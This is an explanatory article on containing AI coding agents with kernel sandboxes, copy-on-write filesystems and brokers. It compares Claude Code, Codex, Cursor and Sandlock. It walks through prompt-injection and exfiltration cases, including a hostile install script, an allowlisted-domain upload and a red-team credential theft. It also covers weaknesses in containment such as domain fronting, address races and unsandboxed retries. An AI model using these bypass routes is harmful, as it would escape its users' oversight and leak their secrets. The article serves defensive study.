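# Containing AI agents with operating-system sandboxes, copy-on-write filesystems and a broker outside the sandbox

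## What a sandbox, a copy-on-write filesystem and a broker each do

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that lets it read files, run commands and use the network. The program passes a task to the model, the model replies with an action, and the program carries out the action and returns the output. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The action is very often a shell command, which is a line of text that starts other programs. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run on a developer's computer, which also holds the developer's email, keys and unfinished work.

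Containing an agent means limiting the damage it can do when it does the wrong thing. A sandbox is a set of limits on what a process (a running program) and its descendants can reach. The operating system or a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) enforces these limits. A copy-on-write filesystem lets the agent change files but saves the changes in a private copy. A broker is a trusted program outside the sandbox that decides whether to allow actions the agent may not take directly, and carries out those it allows.

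### The authority an agent inherits

A process on Linux or macOS runs under the account that started it, and the operating system lets the process do whatever that account may do. When a developer starts an agent, the agent and every command it runs therefore have the developer's permissions. For example, the agent can read the private keys in the developer's home directory because the developer can. Power that a process has only because of the account it runs under is called ambient authority, and the process has it whether or not the task needs it.

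*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, starts from the fact that coding agents run command-line tools with the user's own permissions. On a developer's machine, those permissions cover source code, keys for logging in to other computers, and often access tokens for online services, stored in the project directory.

People have tolerated ambient authority for decades because most programs did roughly what their users wanted. An agent makes that assumption less reliable in two ways, which call for different defences.

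One risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four general-purpose agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way. The hidden text can be in a code repository, a proposed code change, a project's history, a file of instructions for agents, or an outside tool's reply. If the model treats it as part of the task, the attacker chooses the commands the agent runs. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) attributes the danger to the "lethal trifecta", a single context that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

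The other kind of failure happens without an attacker, when an agent misreads a path and deletes the wrong directory, or cleans up files that someone still wanted. Wang and Zheng list unintended deletion alongside stolen keys as a danger. NVIDIA's guidance treats inaccurate output as the user's responsibility, so its controls target attacks. Readers who worry mainly about accidents will need additional controls.

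A fairly crude barrier will stop an agent that has made a mistake, because the agent isn't looking for a way around it, and its user will then want to undo the mistake. An agent under an attacker's direction may try one route after another, and undoing its changes can't retrieve a key that has left the machine. A year without mishaps is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox would hold against an attack. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the United States Air Force, Anderson (1972) complained that the operating systems of the day had controls only against accidents and errors, because their designers had considered only a benign environment.

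In a case between these two, the agent may behave sensibly but install a malicious package. Hostile code then runs with the developer's authority, even though the model followed no hidden instruction. For containment, this is the same problem as a successful prompt injection. Wang and Zheng treat both together in their threat model, where the process in the sandbox may run code that an attacker influenced or consume data that an attacker controls.

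### The limits a kernel can enforce

An agent program can check a command against a list of permitted commands before running it. NVIDIA objects that once the command is running as a separate process, the agent program can't monitor or control what it does. For example, a permitted test runner will execute whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have just written those files.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, is better placed to limit a process. A process can compute what it likes in its own memory, but to open a file, reach the network or signal another process it has to make a system call, a request to the kernel. When a process opens a file, the kernel checks permission and returns a descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. Later reads and writes use the descriptor, and the kernel doesn't check the file's name again. Most of the mechanisms below apply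 when a process opens something, and several don't restrict anything it had open before the limits took effect.

User accounts and file permissions are the oldest of these mechanisms. Each file belongs to an account and a group, and its permissions determine whether the owner, the group and everyone else may read, write or execute it. Permissions can keep one person out of another person's files, but they cannot distinguish an agent from other programs that the same person runs. Giving the agent its own account fixes this, and NVIDIA recommends doing so where possible. However, creating the account usually requires an administrator, and the developer must then arrange for both accounts to share the project.

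Linux namespaces change what a process can see. A process in its own mount namespace has its own arrangement of directories and has no path to a file missing from it. A new network namespace starts with no outside connection. According to Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, user namespaces isolate user and group identities, the root directory, keys and capabilities (the separate parts of an administrator's power). A process can therefore appear to be the administrator inside the namespace while remaining an ordinary user outside it. The tool bubblewrap combines these namespaces. It starts with an empty filesystem, according to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, and the calling program adds the directories that the sandboxed command should have. Its developers call bubblewrap a toolkit because the protection depends entirely on the arguments the calling program supplies.

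Namespaces work well for removing a resource entirely but poorly for restricting it selectively. For example, they can remove the network but cannot permit only one port. Salaün (2026) argues in *Landlock*, the documentation of a competing mechanism, that namespaces were not designed for access control and that their complexity is a risk. An ordinary process can create a user namespace and hold every capability inside it, which gives the process access to parts of the kernel it could not otherwise reach.

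Landlock lets an ordinary process give up rights without an administrator. The process lists the types of action to restrict and writes rules for what remains allowed, for example reading and executing files under one directory and writing under another. Once the process applies these rules to itself, the kernel refuses every action of the listed types that no rule allows. All its later descendants inherit the restrictions, which nobody can remove. A process can only add more layers of rules, up to 16 in total, and an access succeeds only if every layer and the ordinary file permissions allow it. Newer versions also cover network ports, signals to processes outside the sandbox, the use of capabilities and namespaces, and connections to the local sockets that programs on the same machine use to exchange messages.

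As of October 2026, Landlock cannot restrict several operations on files, including changing a file's permissions or owner and looking up its size and dates. Its network rules apply to ports, not to particular servers, so a process allowed to connect to port 443, the usual port for secure web traffic, can connect to any server that listens on that port. Older kernels also lack some of Landlock's restrictions, and Salaün recommends that programs apply the ones that are available. This is sensible for a program hardening itself, but it means that the same sandbox can be weaker on one computer than on another.

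Seccomp filters system calls. A process installs a small filter program, and the kernel runs it at each call to decide whether to allow the call, return an error or kill the process. Child processes inherit the filter. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a filter can check a call's number and arguments but cannot follow a pointer, which is an argument that gives only the memory address of the data. File names and network addresses are passed as pointers, so a filter can forbid a whole kind of call but cannot allow one file to be opened while refusing another. This restriction is deliberate, because data in the process's memory might change after the check. The same document says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for building one. A filter can also suspend a call and pass it to a program outside the sandbox, such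 as a broker, for a decision.

On macOS the corresponding mechanism is Seatbelt. It runs a process and all its descendants under one profile, a list of rules that allow or deny operations such as writing within a certain directory or opening a network connection. NVIDIA gives Seatbelt as its example of a control that covers every process in the sandbox, including those that a permitted tool launches indirectly. A single profile can do much of what requires namespaces, Landlock and seccomp together on Linux. Profiles cannot allow or deny connections by hostname, and Apple publishes little about the profile language.

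None of these mechanisms can limit an agent to downloading from a particular package registry. An agent needs the network to reach the model, fetch packages and read documentation, so designers use an egress allowlist, a list of the network destinations that the agent may reach. Wang and Zheng hold that a list of addresses and ports is necessary but not sufficient, because one permitted address can serve both a legitimate site and an endpoint that an attacker controls. Whether a request should be allowed often depends on its host name, web path and type, which a kernel rule fixed in advance cannot take into account.

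### Changes in a private copy

Copy-on-write is a way of sharing data in which changes go to a private copy and the original stays as it was. With a copy-on-write filesystem, the agent can see the whole project and edit or delete files in it without changing the real ones. Somebody then inspects the differences and either discards them or applies them to the real files. Applying them is called the commit, which is different from a git commit. The section on AgentFS explains how an overlay does this by laying the agent's changes over the real files.

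A copy-on-write filesystem works well against an agent's mistakes, because even its worst deletion doesn't affect the original files until the commit. It protects much less against an attacker, who can still read secrets in the private copy, and discarding file changes can't undo a message already sent over the network. It also postpones the work of catching harmful changes until the commit, when somebody has to notice one harmful file among hundreds of harmless ones.

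Access rules can also fail to protect files on a copy-on-write filesystem. Linux's overlay filesystem combines an upper and a lower layer into a merged view, and Salaün notes that Landlock treats the layers and the merged view as separate sets of files. A rule that protects a directory in one of the layers therefore does not protect the same directory in the merged view.

### The broker and its duties

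A sandbox with no network and no secrets would be fairly safe, but the agent in it could do little of the work people want from it. A program outside the sandbox, called the broker, has to download packages and sign in to services for the agent. The literature also calls the broker a supervisor, a proxy or a gateway, depending on which of its tasks is being discussed.

Its duties come to five:

- It decides, request by request, using facts that exist only at that moment: which server, which file, which arguments.
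- It acts on the agent's behalf, so that the agent receives the result of an operation and never the power to perform it.
- It holds the secrets.
- It asks the human when the rules give no answer.
- It keeps a record of requests, decisions and results.

Credential injection is the usual way to let an agent use a service that requires a secret while keeping the secret outside the sandbox. The agent sends a request without the secret, and the broker, if it approves, adds the secret and forwards the request. An attacker who fully takes over the agent then has no secret to steal, but can still ask the broker to use it, so preventing misuse depends on which requests the broker approves. NVIDIA lists secret injection among its recommended controls.

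Asking the human is the weakest of the five in practice. NVIDIA observes that when approval requests are frequent, people get used to them and approve without reading. It also rejects letting one approval cover similar actions later, at least for actions that break the isolation rules. It prefers to let the agent read and write freely in the project, apart from configuration files, to allow a few named exceptions, and to require case-by-case approval for the rest. Under NVIDIA's scheme, the agent may not change its own configuration even with approval; only the user may, by hand. This restriction seems right to the extent that an attacker can predict a tired user's response more easily than the behavior of any other part of the system.

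The kernel can log a refused access, but the entry lacks the request's context and the reason for the decision. The log also has to be stored where the agent cannot write, because a competent attacker would otherwise start by altering it.

### Why the check belongs outside the agent

Whoever controls the agent's process can alter any check that the process performs, because the check is code and data inside it. A prompt injection changes what the model writes and leaves the agent program's code as it was, but the model's next command can still get around a check in that code. The command runs under the same account as the agent program, so without a sandbox it can rewrite the settings that list the permitted commands. NVIDIA warns about this because many agents keep such settings in the project directory.

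Instructions to the model are weaker still. Pirch and colleagues note that the security guidance in an agent's instruction files works only through the model, so later text can override it. All four agents in their study (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) enforced file access with the same privileges they used to process input, and several of the protections failed against an attacker with modest means. The study excludes coding agents on the grounds that their makers control the environment more tightly, so applying its results to Claude Code or Codex would require further evidence. However, the principle the four agents broke, privilege separation, applies to any agent. It requires that the component handling hostile input not hold the privileges itself.

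Anderson's report is the classic statement of what an outside check must satisfy. His panel faced a computer that people with different security clearances shared, any of whom might write a malicious program. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference by any program to any other program, data or device with a list of what is permitted for that user. The list is in effect a table with the active parties in its rows, the things they might use in its columns and the permitted actions in the cells. The panel set three requirements for the mechanism:

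1. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise nothing it decides can be relied on.
2. It must always be invoked. If some group of programs is exempt, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because without that nobody can know that it works.

Anderson checked the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III, against the requirements. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own region of memory, which made a passable monitor. But the register's check was not always in force, because a program had to call the operating system to read from a disk, and most of the operating system ran with the check suspended. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it was far too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and several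 attempts to break into it had already succeeded.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, named the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. For an agent, this means that every effect it has on the outside must pass a check it cannot avoid. The kernel mechanisms come close for the effects their rules can describe, because descendant processes inherit the limits and cannot remove them. A broker extends mediation to web requests and the use of secrets, but only if the sandbox closes every other way out, since the agent could use any remaining route to bypass the broker's rules.

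Anderson's clause about exempt programs is the easiest to overlook here. Under it, any program outside the sandbox that acts at the agent's request is part of the security mechanism, even if the program's author never thought about agents.

Today's sandboxes fall short on size because they all rely on a kernel far larger than GCOS III. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine with its own kernel where possible, which shifts trust to the smaller body of code that runs the virtual machine. Anderson held that a system not designed for security from the start has little chance of becoming secure by retrofit, so he would probably have been unimpressed by a sandbox added around an agent on an ordinary desktop system. One can claim only that the sandbox reduces the number of components that have to be right.

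### Deciding and acting in the same place

The program outside the sandbox can either approve or refuse a request and leave the action to the process inside, or carry out the action itself. Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004) built sandboxes of both kinds and compared them in *Ostia*.

Their earlier sandbox, J2, used what they call a filtering architecture. When a sandboxed process makes a sensitive system call, the kernel pauses the process and carries out the call only if a monitor outside the sandbox approves it. This design is vulnerable to check-to-use races, in which something changes after it is checked but before it is used. For example, another process can make a file name refer to a different file after the monitor has approved the call. To prevent such races, J2 copied the arguments of each call into protected memory, which took about a quarter of the code in its kernel module,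 and blocked programs with more than one thread. It still could not prevent races in which part of a path becomes a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, and Garfinkel and colleagues knew of no filtering sandbox that could.

Ostia uses a delegating architecture. Its kernel module blocks a fixed set of system calls without consulting a policy. A small library inside the process turns each blocked call into a request to the broker (called an "agent" in the paper, which predates the use of that word for language models). The broker checks the policy, opens the file itself and passes back the descriptor. The process then reads and writes directly, so mediation adds overhead only when a file is opened. Because the broker both checks the request and carries it out, the sandboxed process cannot change the arguments between those steps.

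Delegation alone does not eliminate races, because other programs still share the filesystem and a broker that opens files carelessly is as easy to fool as any other careless program. Garfinkel and colleagues describe the remaining problem as the much-studied one of how an ordinary application can open files safely.

The design also shrank the most dangerous code. Ostia's kernel module had about 200 lines of C, compared with 1,400 for J2's, and took days rather than weeks to write. The programs outside the sandbox were nearly equal in size, at 3,200 lines for Ostia's broker and 3,000 for J2's monitor. Ostia's library added 1,000 lines, but these don't need to be trusted, because the kernel still refuses direct calls from a hostile program that tampers with the library. The paper concedes that line counts are a rough measure. The location of the code matters more, because a flaw in the kernel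 module can expose the whole machine, while a flaw in the broker generally defeats only the sandbox. A flaw in a broker that also holds passwords would be much worse than one in Ostia's.

Salaün's documentation warns against enforcing kernel restrictions from an outside process because of race conditions and because the process may mirror the kernel's state incorrectly. Races are mainly a problem for filtering, but incorrect state also affects delegation. Ostia's broker had to track each process's current directory, identity and default permissions for new files, and any error there would make it act on the wrong object. It is therefore reasonable to have the kernel enforce every rule that can be fixed in advance, and to delegate to the broker only decisions that depend on circumstances at the time of the call. Linux now supports this through seccomp, which lets a broker receive a suspended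 call, perform the operation itself and place the resulting descriptor in the waiting process. The kernel documentation cautions that the broker should copy the arguments into its own memory before deciding anything.

### A package with a hostile install script

One example will serve to compare the designs. A developer asks a coding agent to add a feature, and the agent decides that the project needs a certain package. It runs the package manager, as a developer would. The package brings an install script, a program that runs automatically during installation, and an attacker has written it. The script makes five attempts:

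- It tries to read a private key in the developer's home directory.
- It tries to send the key to a server of the attacker's.
- It tries to delete files outside the project.
- It leaves a handoff file in the project, meaning a file that the agent may write and that a program outside the sandbox later executes or obeys. An editor's settings can be such a file, and so can the agent's own.
- It asks a local service, already running under the developer's account and outside any sandbox, to do something on its behalf.

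On an ordinary machine, accounts and file permissions don't prevent any of these, because the script has the developer's ambient authority. Refusing everything wouldn't work either, because the installation has to reach the package registry and write many new files into the project, which the developer wants to keep. A design handles the example if the package works afterwards, the key has stayed where it was, the developer's other files are intact, and neither the handoff file nor the local service has given the script any power that the sandbox denied it.

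## Claude Code and Codex: a sandbox around each command and a network proxy outside it

Claude Code and Codex run the model's shell commands in a sandbox and leave the agent program outside it. The agent program starts each command under limits that the kernel enforces. If a command is allowed to use the network, its traffic can go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections and can block them. The agent program and the proxy together serve as the broker.

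As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. It works on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (the Linux environment inside Windows), but not on native Windows. Codex uses its sandbox in its default mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, and also has one for native Windows.

### A command in Claude Code on Linux

When the model issues a package manager command, as in the hostile install script example, Claude Code first checks the command's text against the user's permission rules. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, it runs most commands without asking, because the sandbox limits the harm they can do. A few still need permission, such as deletions aimed at critical directories. In regular mode, the user gets the same prompts as without a sandbox. The kernel enforces the same limits in both modes.

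Claude Code uses Anthropic's open-source sandbox-runtime package to start the command through bubblewrap. The command gets its own view of the filesystem, with only certain directories writable, and an empty network namespace. The install script inherits both limits from the package manager that launched it.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the command's route to the proxy as a Unix socket (a local socket between programs). A small program called socat relays the traffic. Claude Code also sets environment variables that direct tools' connections to the proxy. Package managers and git over HTTPS read these variables, so they can connect to any host the proxy allows. Most database drivers and plain ssh ignore them, so they cannot connect even to an allowed host.

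This is inconvenient but safe. The variables only help cooperative programs find the proxy, while the empty network namespace enforces the restriction. A hostile script that clears the variables only loses its connection.

The Linux sandbox has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets. Without it, the file and network limits still apply, but commands may be able to contact other programs through their sockets. The section on programs already running as the same user covers what those programs might do for an attacker.

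### The same command on macOS

On macOS, a Seatbelt profile limits file access and blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. According to *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime*, a third-party guide, the proxy listens on local network ports instead of Unix sockets.

On Linux, "localhost" inside the sandbox is private to the command, so the command can't reach a development server running elsewhere on the machine. On macOS, it is the machine's real localhost, and the sandbox profile has to block it. A developer whose tests need a local database can lift the block, but the setting opens every local port. Anthropic warns that the command could then use a service without a password, such as a debugger, to act outside the sandbox.

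The profile also blocks Apple Events, the messages Mac programs use to send each other commands. Allowing them lets a sandboxed command launch other applications outside the sandbox, and Claude Code accepts the setting that allows them only from the user or an administrator, not from a project's files.

### What a command can read and write

By default, a sandboxed command can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. The install script therefore cannot delete the developer's files elsewhere. It can still delete anything writable in the project, because it runs on the real files and the sandbox keeps no copy.

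Reads are much less restricted. A command can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold keys and passwords, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that a compromised Claude Code could not steal the user's SSH keys. Under the default settings, that claim depends entirely on the network limits, because the install script can read the private key.

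The user can close this gap in several ways. One setting denies commands access to the home directory and other places where people keep files, apart from the working directories and some listed exceptions. Other settings block access to particular files or remove particular environment variables. Claude Code can also mask a secret, a form of credential injection in which the command receives a placeholder and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to hosts the user has chosen. To do this, the proxy must decrypt the traffic, using a feature Anthropic still labels experimental. On macOS, Claude Code can mask environment variables but not files, so it blocks commands from reading those files instead.

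The install script's fourth attempt was to leave a handoff file in the project. Even in directories where a command may otherwise write, Claude Code denies writes to its own settings, lists of tool servers, shell startup files, the settings directories of two common editor families, and git's configuration and hooks (programs that git runs automatically). The user can't lift these denials with an ordinary permission and would have to switch off file isolation altogether.

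A file that doesn't exist yet is awkward to protect on Linux, so Claude Code puts an empty read-only placeholder where the file would be while the command runs, and removes it afterwards. The documentation also describes protection against a command turning the working directory itself into something git would treat as a repository, with its own configuration. These details suggest how the list grew, because somebody has to think of every file that some outside program trusts. A build script that the developer later runs in an ordinary terminal is also a handoff file, but no list could include it without stopping the agent from doing its job.

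Anthropic says that file and network limits are each ineffective without the other. A command with unrestricted network access could send out anything it can read, and one with unrestricted write access could gain network access by altering a file that later runs outside the sandbox.

### Codex and Cursor

Codex uses similar sandboxing tools. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Seatbelt profiles on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. In the default workspace-write mode, commands can write to the project and to temporary directories.

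Codex's default read access is almost the same as Claude Code's. On Linux, Codex presents the whole disk as read-only and then lays the writable project over it, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*. The two tools differ more in how a user restricts reads. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system of permission profiles, still in beta, in which a custom profile can start with the few system paths that common tools need and add the project. Claude Code's documentation mostly describes starting with broad access and making exceptions.

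Such limits are worth testing. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for its own users, warned that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer, however it was configured. Codex changes quickly, so the finding may be out of date. OpenAI supplies a command that runs any program under the sandbox, and a user can use it to check in a minute whether the sandbox blocks access to a denied file.

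Codex also protects a different set of paths in the project. It makes git's entire directory read-only, along with two directories of agent configuration where they exist. It doesn't protect an editor's settings by default, but a custom profile can add them. Because a git commit writes to git's directory, a sandboxed command in Codex needs approval to make one, while in Claude Code it doesn't. But the restriction also prevents a mistaken command in Codex from damaging the history the developer would use to recover.

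The defaults differ most on network access. Codex gives commands none, while Claude Code starts with an empty list of allowed domains and asks the user when a command tries to reach a new one. Installing a package in Codex therefore means either approving a command that needs the network or changing the configuration. Turning on network access alone gives commands unrestricted connections, because the proxy that enforces domain rules is a separate feature that is off by default. Enabling the proxy without network access does nothing, so users need both settings to get an egress allowlist.

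Some users turn network access on. Course slides from UT Austin recommend it to students because installs fail without it. OpenAI describes a stricter managed policy for its own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, follows the same pattern with different parts. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains why Cursor chose Seatbelt on macOS. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. On Linux, Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp directly. It uses an overlay to replace files the user has told Cursor to ignore with locked copies that cannot be read. Because seccomp cannot filter by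 path, Cursor has to find those files when it starts the sandbox, which is the slowest part of startup.

### What a proxy can decide from a domain name

When a tool opens an encrypted web connection through a proxy, it sends the proxy the server's name and port. Claude Code's proxy compares the name with its lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name is allowed, the proxy relays the encrypted data but cannot read it, so it can't check which page the tool requests, which account the tool uses, whether the tool is downloading or uploading, or what the data contains.

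The decision therefore covers every use of a domain. The install script cannot send the developer's key to an unlisted server without approval. But if the user has allowed github.com, where anyone can open an account, the script may be able to send the key to the attacker's account there. Anthropic gives github.com as its example of an allowed domain broad enough to let data out.

This happened in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine. Its allowlist included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes an outside researcher's report, which showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The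 proxy let the traffic through because the destination was on the allowlist.

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations, because it grants every function that the domain offers. Anthropic fixed this for its own service with a proxy that reads requests and accepts only those carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works there. The fix required knowledge of that one service, so it doesn't carry over to the other domains on an allowlist.

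The cloud version of Claude Code handles git traffic similarly. The git program inside the sandbox has only a limited credential. Anthropic's proxy checks that credential and the content of the operation, for example whether it pushes to the permitted branch, before attaching the real token. The proxy can therefore distinguish permitted from forbidden pushes to the same domain, which a check of the domain name alone cannot do.

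The domain name is also weak evidence of which site a command is reaching, because the command supplies the name. Some large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a client may be able to name an allowed site to the proxy but request a different one inside the encrypted connection, a technique called domain fronting. Anthropic advises anyone who needs stronger guarantees to run a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. That proxy has to do all the filtering, because Claude Code's domain lists don't apply to traffic that passes through it.

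A domain's owner controls which numerical addresses its name resolves to, so an allowed name could point back at the developer's own machine. Claude Code's proxy refuses a name that resolves only to local addresses, though versions before 2.1.284 connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. Codex makes a similar check, but OpenAI concedes that the address may change between the check and the connection, and that the only way to prevent this is to connect to the same address that was checked. This is the kind of check-to-use race that affected J2, with a domain name instead of a file name.

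An early version of sandbox-runtime had a simpler failure. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, the package did not properly enforce its network limits when the policy contained no allowed domains, so a user who allowed nothing could have had less protection than one who allowed a single site. Version 0.0.16 fixed this. Anthropic's general lesson from its own incidents is that the established components held, while the parts it had written itself, such as the Cowork proxy, failed.

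### What lies inside the boundary

In Claude Code, the sandbox covers the shell commands that the model runs and the processes they start. The following run outside it:

- the Claude Code process itself;
- its built-in tools for reading, editing and writing files and for fetching and searching the web;
- hooks, which are commands the user has configured to run at certain events;
- local tool servers, separate programs that offer the agent extra functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP);
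- helper programs such as language servers, and usually the commands that the user types at Claude Code's own shell prompt.

The built-in tools obey permission rules instead of the kernel's limits. A sandbox setting that denies a file to commands therefore does not stop the built-in reading tool from opening it, and the sandbox's list of domains does not limit the built-in web tool. However, Claude Code adds permission rules on files to the sandbox's configuration, so a user who wants a file closed to the agent by every route should deny it with a permission rule.

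Hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. The sandbox around shell commands does not protect against an attacker who can influence what a tool server does. Anderson's rule about exempt programs applies to each of these components.

Claude Code was once exposed in this way at startup too. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a project's settings could define a hook, and Claude Code read those settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything from the project.

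OpenAI writes that the Codex sandbox applies to spawned commands and not only to built-in file operations, which implies that the built-in operations are restricted too. The Codex program itself must be able to reach the model while its commands have no network access, so it cannot be under the same limits. Calls to outside tools go through approvals. Codex always asks before a call that the tool's own description marks as destructive, so this safeguard depends on the description being accurate. Web search is also separate from commands' network access, and by default it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, not live pages.

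A user who wants everything behind one boundary can run the whole agent program inside a container, a virtual machine or, for Claude Code, sandbox-runtime. The agent must then be able to connect to its model from inside the boundary, and an attack there could reach any credentials the agent uses.

### Retrying a command outside the sandbox

Some legitimate commands fail in a sandbox. Docker, which manages containers, does not work in Claude Code's at all. When a command fails, the model can ask Claude Code to run it again with no sandbox. The decision depends on the permission mode:

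| Permission mode in Claude Code | What happens to the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of edits | The user gets a prompt |
| Auto | A second model, called a classifier, reviews the command |
| "Don't ask" | Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass permissions | The command runs without a prompt |

Existing rules can change these outcomes. If a user once allowed a download tool to run without prompts, that rule also approves an unsandboxed retry of the same tool without a prompt. The user may have had a sandboxed command in mind but has allowed one with full authority.

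Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false forbids retries outside the sandbox, but commands can still run there in two ways. First, unless `failIfUnavailable` is true, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox when the sandbox cannot start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that some agents' sandboxes silently fall back like this inside containers. Second, commands listed in `excludedCommands` always run outside the sandbox. Listing a tool that executes a file in the project is dangerous because the model can write the file and then run it with the user's full access.

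Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could re-enable the retry after the user had disabled it, so a downloaded repository could loosen its own containment. Project settings can no longer override the user's choice. If an administrator disables the retry, or the user does so when starting the program, Claude Code also ignores other settings in the repository that would weaken the sandbox.

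Codex has separate settings for what commands can do and when it asks the user for approval. Under the "on-request" policy, it asks before running a command outside the sandbox. Under "never", it doesn't ask, and commands stay within the limits of the sandbox mode unless a rule allows a particular command outside. Combining "never" with the "workspace-write" mode is close to Claude Code's strict setting. Combining it with "danger-full-access" removes both the sandbox limits and the approval prompts. Administrators can block "danger-full-access", as OpenAI does for its own staff.

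Codex can also send approval requests to a reviewing model instead of the user. The model looks for signs of data theft, credential searches, lasting damage to security and destructive actions, and Codex blocks the action if the review fails or times out. The model doesn't get tired, but it can be wrong, and hostile text may influence it. Anthropic reports that the equivalent classifier in Claude Code misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic treats the classifier as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

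Anthropic considers the retry a structural weakness. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can make that process run a command outside it. The first version of Cowork had no such process because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out because any failure of the virtual machine made the product unusable, but kept code execution inside.

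### What the figures on prompts measure

The vendors' main published numbers are about interruptions. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal usage. It did not say how many users or sessions this covered, over what period, or how it made the comparison. Anthropic's staff are also unusual users, who presumably know the tool well.

Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The post also gives no sample size or method. About a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox. If users chose whether to turn it on, the sandboxed and unsandboxed agents may have differed in other ways. A stop in Cursor and a prompt in Claude Code may not be the same event, so the two percentages don't show which sandbox works better.

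Both numbers measure convenience, since a sandbox that approved everything and blocked nothing would reduce prompts by 100%. Evidence about containment has to come from attempts to break out, such as the attacks described in the section on Zero-Trust Agent Cells.

Fewer prompts may still help security indirectly, if people read the remaining ones more carefully. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and the company says their attention declined as approvals accumulated. The percentage alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands a coding agent proposes are probably harmless. Neither vendor has published a test of whether sandbox users catch more of the harmful commands.

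Cursor's agents at first kept repeating commands that the sandbox had blocked. They recovered much better after Cursor changed the error messages to name the limit responsible and, in some cases, to recommend requesting more permissions. But these messages also encourage agents to make such requests, and each one goes to the user, whose attention the sandbox was meant to spare.

Anthropic's stated reasons for containment have shifted accordingly. In its November 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised that the sandbox would keep the system secure even if an attacker manipulated the model, and listed data theft through attacker-controlled servers among the things the sandbox prevented. The current documentation says that sandboxing reduces risk but is "not a complete isolation boundary". In the 2026 post, Anthropic puts limits on the environment first and treats the model's judgement as a further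 layer that will sometimes fail.

An internal exercise in February 2026 supports that order. A researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on outgoing traffic and on which files Claude could read would have stopped the attack.

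Claude Code's default sandbox would have provided only part of that. A command could still have read the credentials, and Claude Code would have asked the employee, whom the attacker had already persuaded, to approve the connection to an unfamiliar server. Stopping the theft without relying on the employee requires changing the defaults to deny the agent access to the credential file and to refuse unlisted domains instead of asking for approval.

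## Sandlock: fixed rules in the kernel and a supervisor for the rest

Sandlock is an open-source sandbox for Linux that Wang and Zheng published in May 2026. Its defaults are stricter than those of Claude Code and Codex. A command can read only the directories that the user lists, and it has no network access until a rule permits a destination. In the hostile install script example, the script can't read the private key unless the user has listed the directory that contains it.

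Sandlock combines Landlock and seccomp with a broker, which Wang and Zheng call a supervisor. It doesn't need administrator privileges, a container image or namespaces. Sandlock assigns each decision to the earliest part of the system that can make it soundly. If the user can decide something before the command starts, Sandlock turns that decision into a kernel rule. If the decision depends on what the command does, the broker makes it. If neither the kernel nor the broker can decide without a race, Sandlock refuses the operation.

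| Decision | Where Sandlock makes it |
|---|---|
| Which directories a command may read or write | Landlock |
| Which TCP ports it may connect to, on any server | Landlock |
| Whether it may create a UDP socket at all | Seccomp filter |
| Which servers it may connect to | Broker |
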